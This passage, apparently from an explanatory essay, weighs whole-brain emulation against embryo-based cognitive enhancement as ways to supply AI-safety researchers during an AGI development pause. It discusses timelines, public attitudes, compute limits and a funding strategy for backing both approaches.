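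But enhanced children would have their own plans. A government could create thousands of them and find that most wanted to be doctors or musicians. Some might join AI companies and make a pause harder to maintain. Supporters of emulation could choose an adult volunteer who already wanted to work on AI safety. However, a personal emulation is harder to make than a generic one, and it might later change its mind.

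Public opposition could delay the embryo methods longer than the biology does. In surveys cited on the EA Forum, only 13% to 28% of people approved of testing embryos for intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom note that attitudes to in vitro fertilisation were similarly negative before the first such baby was born in 1978, then improved dramatically. Opinion of the embryo methods could also improve after a healthy birth, or worsen if a child were injured. Emulation has attracted less public attention, and opinion could turn against it if the first emulation appeared to suffer.

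### The best case for each, and for both

The case for emulation is strongest if a pause comes late and very capable AI does most of the research. An emulation of a trusted adult could then be working within a couple of years, when a child conceived at the start of the pause would still be a toddler. Emulation could also be the better option in a long pause if scientists found that wiring and a few molecular labels were enough to model a brain, and if compression made emulations cheap.

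The case for biological enhancement is strongest if a pause starts early and lasts 30 years or more. Evolution has already produced people of exceptional ability, so biologists need to know which genomes tend to produce such people and how to grow a healthy embryo from a chosen genome, but not how a brain thinks. The work needs no large computers, so it fits easily within the chip limits in MIRI's draft agreement. It also reveals little about how to build AGI, whereas research on the brain's learning rules might reveal a lot.

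Funding both would make sense for someone who expected a long pause, because different scientific problems could stop each of them. Suppose each has a 40% chance of succeeding before the pause ends. If the two chances were independent, the chance that at least one succeeded would be

1 − 0.6<sup>2</sup> = 64%

The true benefit would be smaller, because both approaches would fail if the pause ended early. But enhanced researchers might help finish the emulation by solving the parts of neuroscience that money alone can't speed up.

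A funder could afford to support early work on both emulation and biological enhancement for several years, then spend more on whichever had solved its main scientific problem. Research on lab-grown eggs and sperm would cost little compared with a human emulation, and about $100 million would pay for emulations of small animals. A funder worried about speeding up AGI could start with reproductive biology and brain mapping, and leave research on the brain's learning rules until AGI development was paused.
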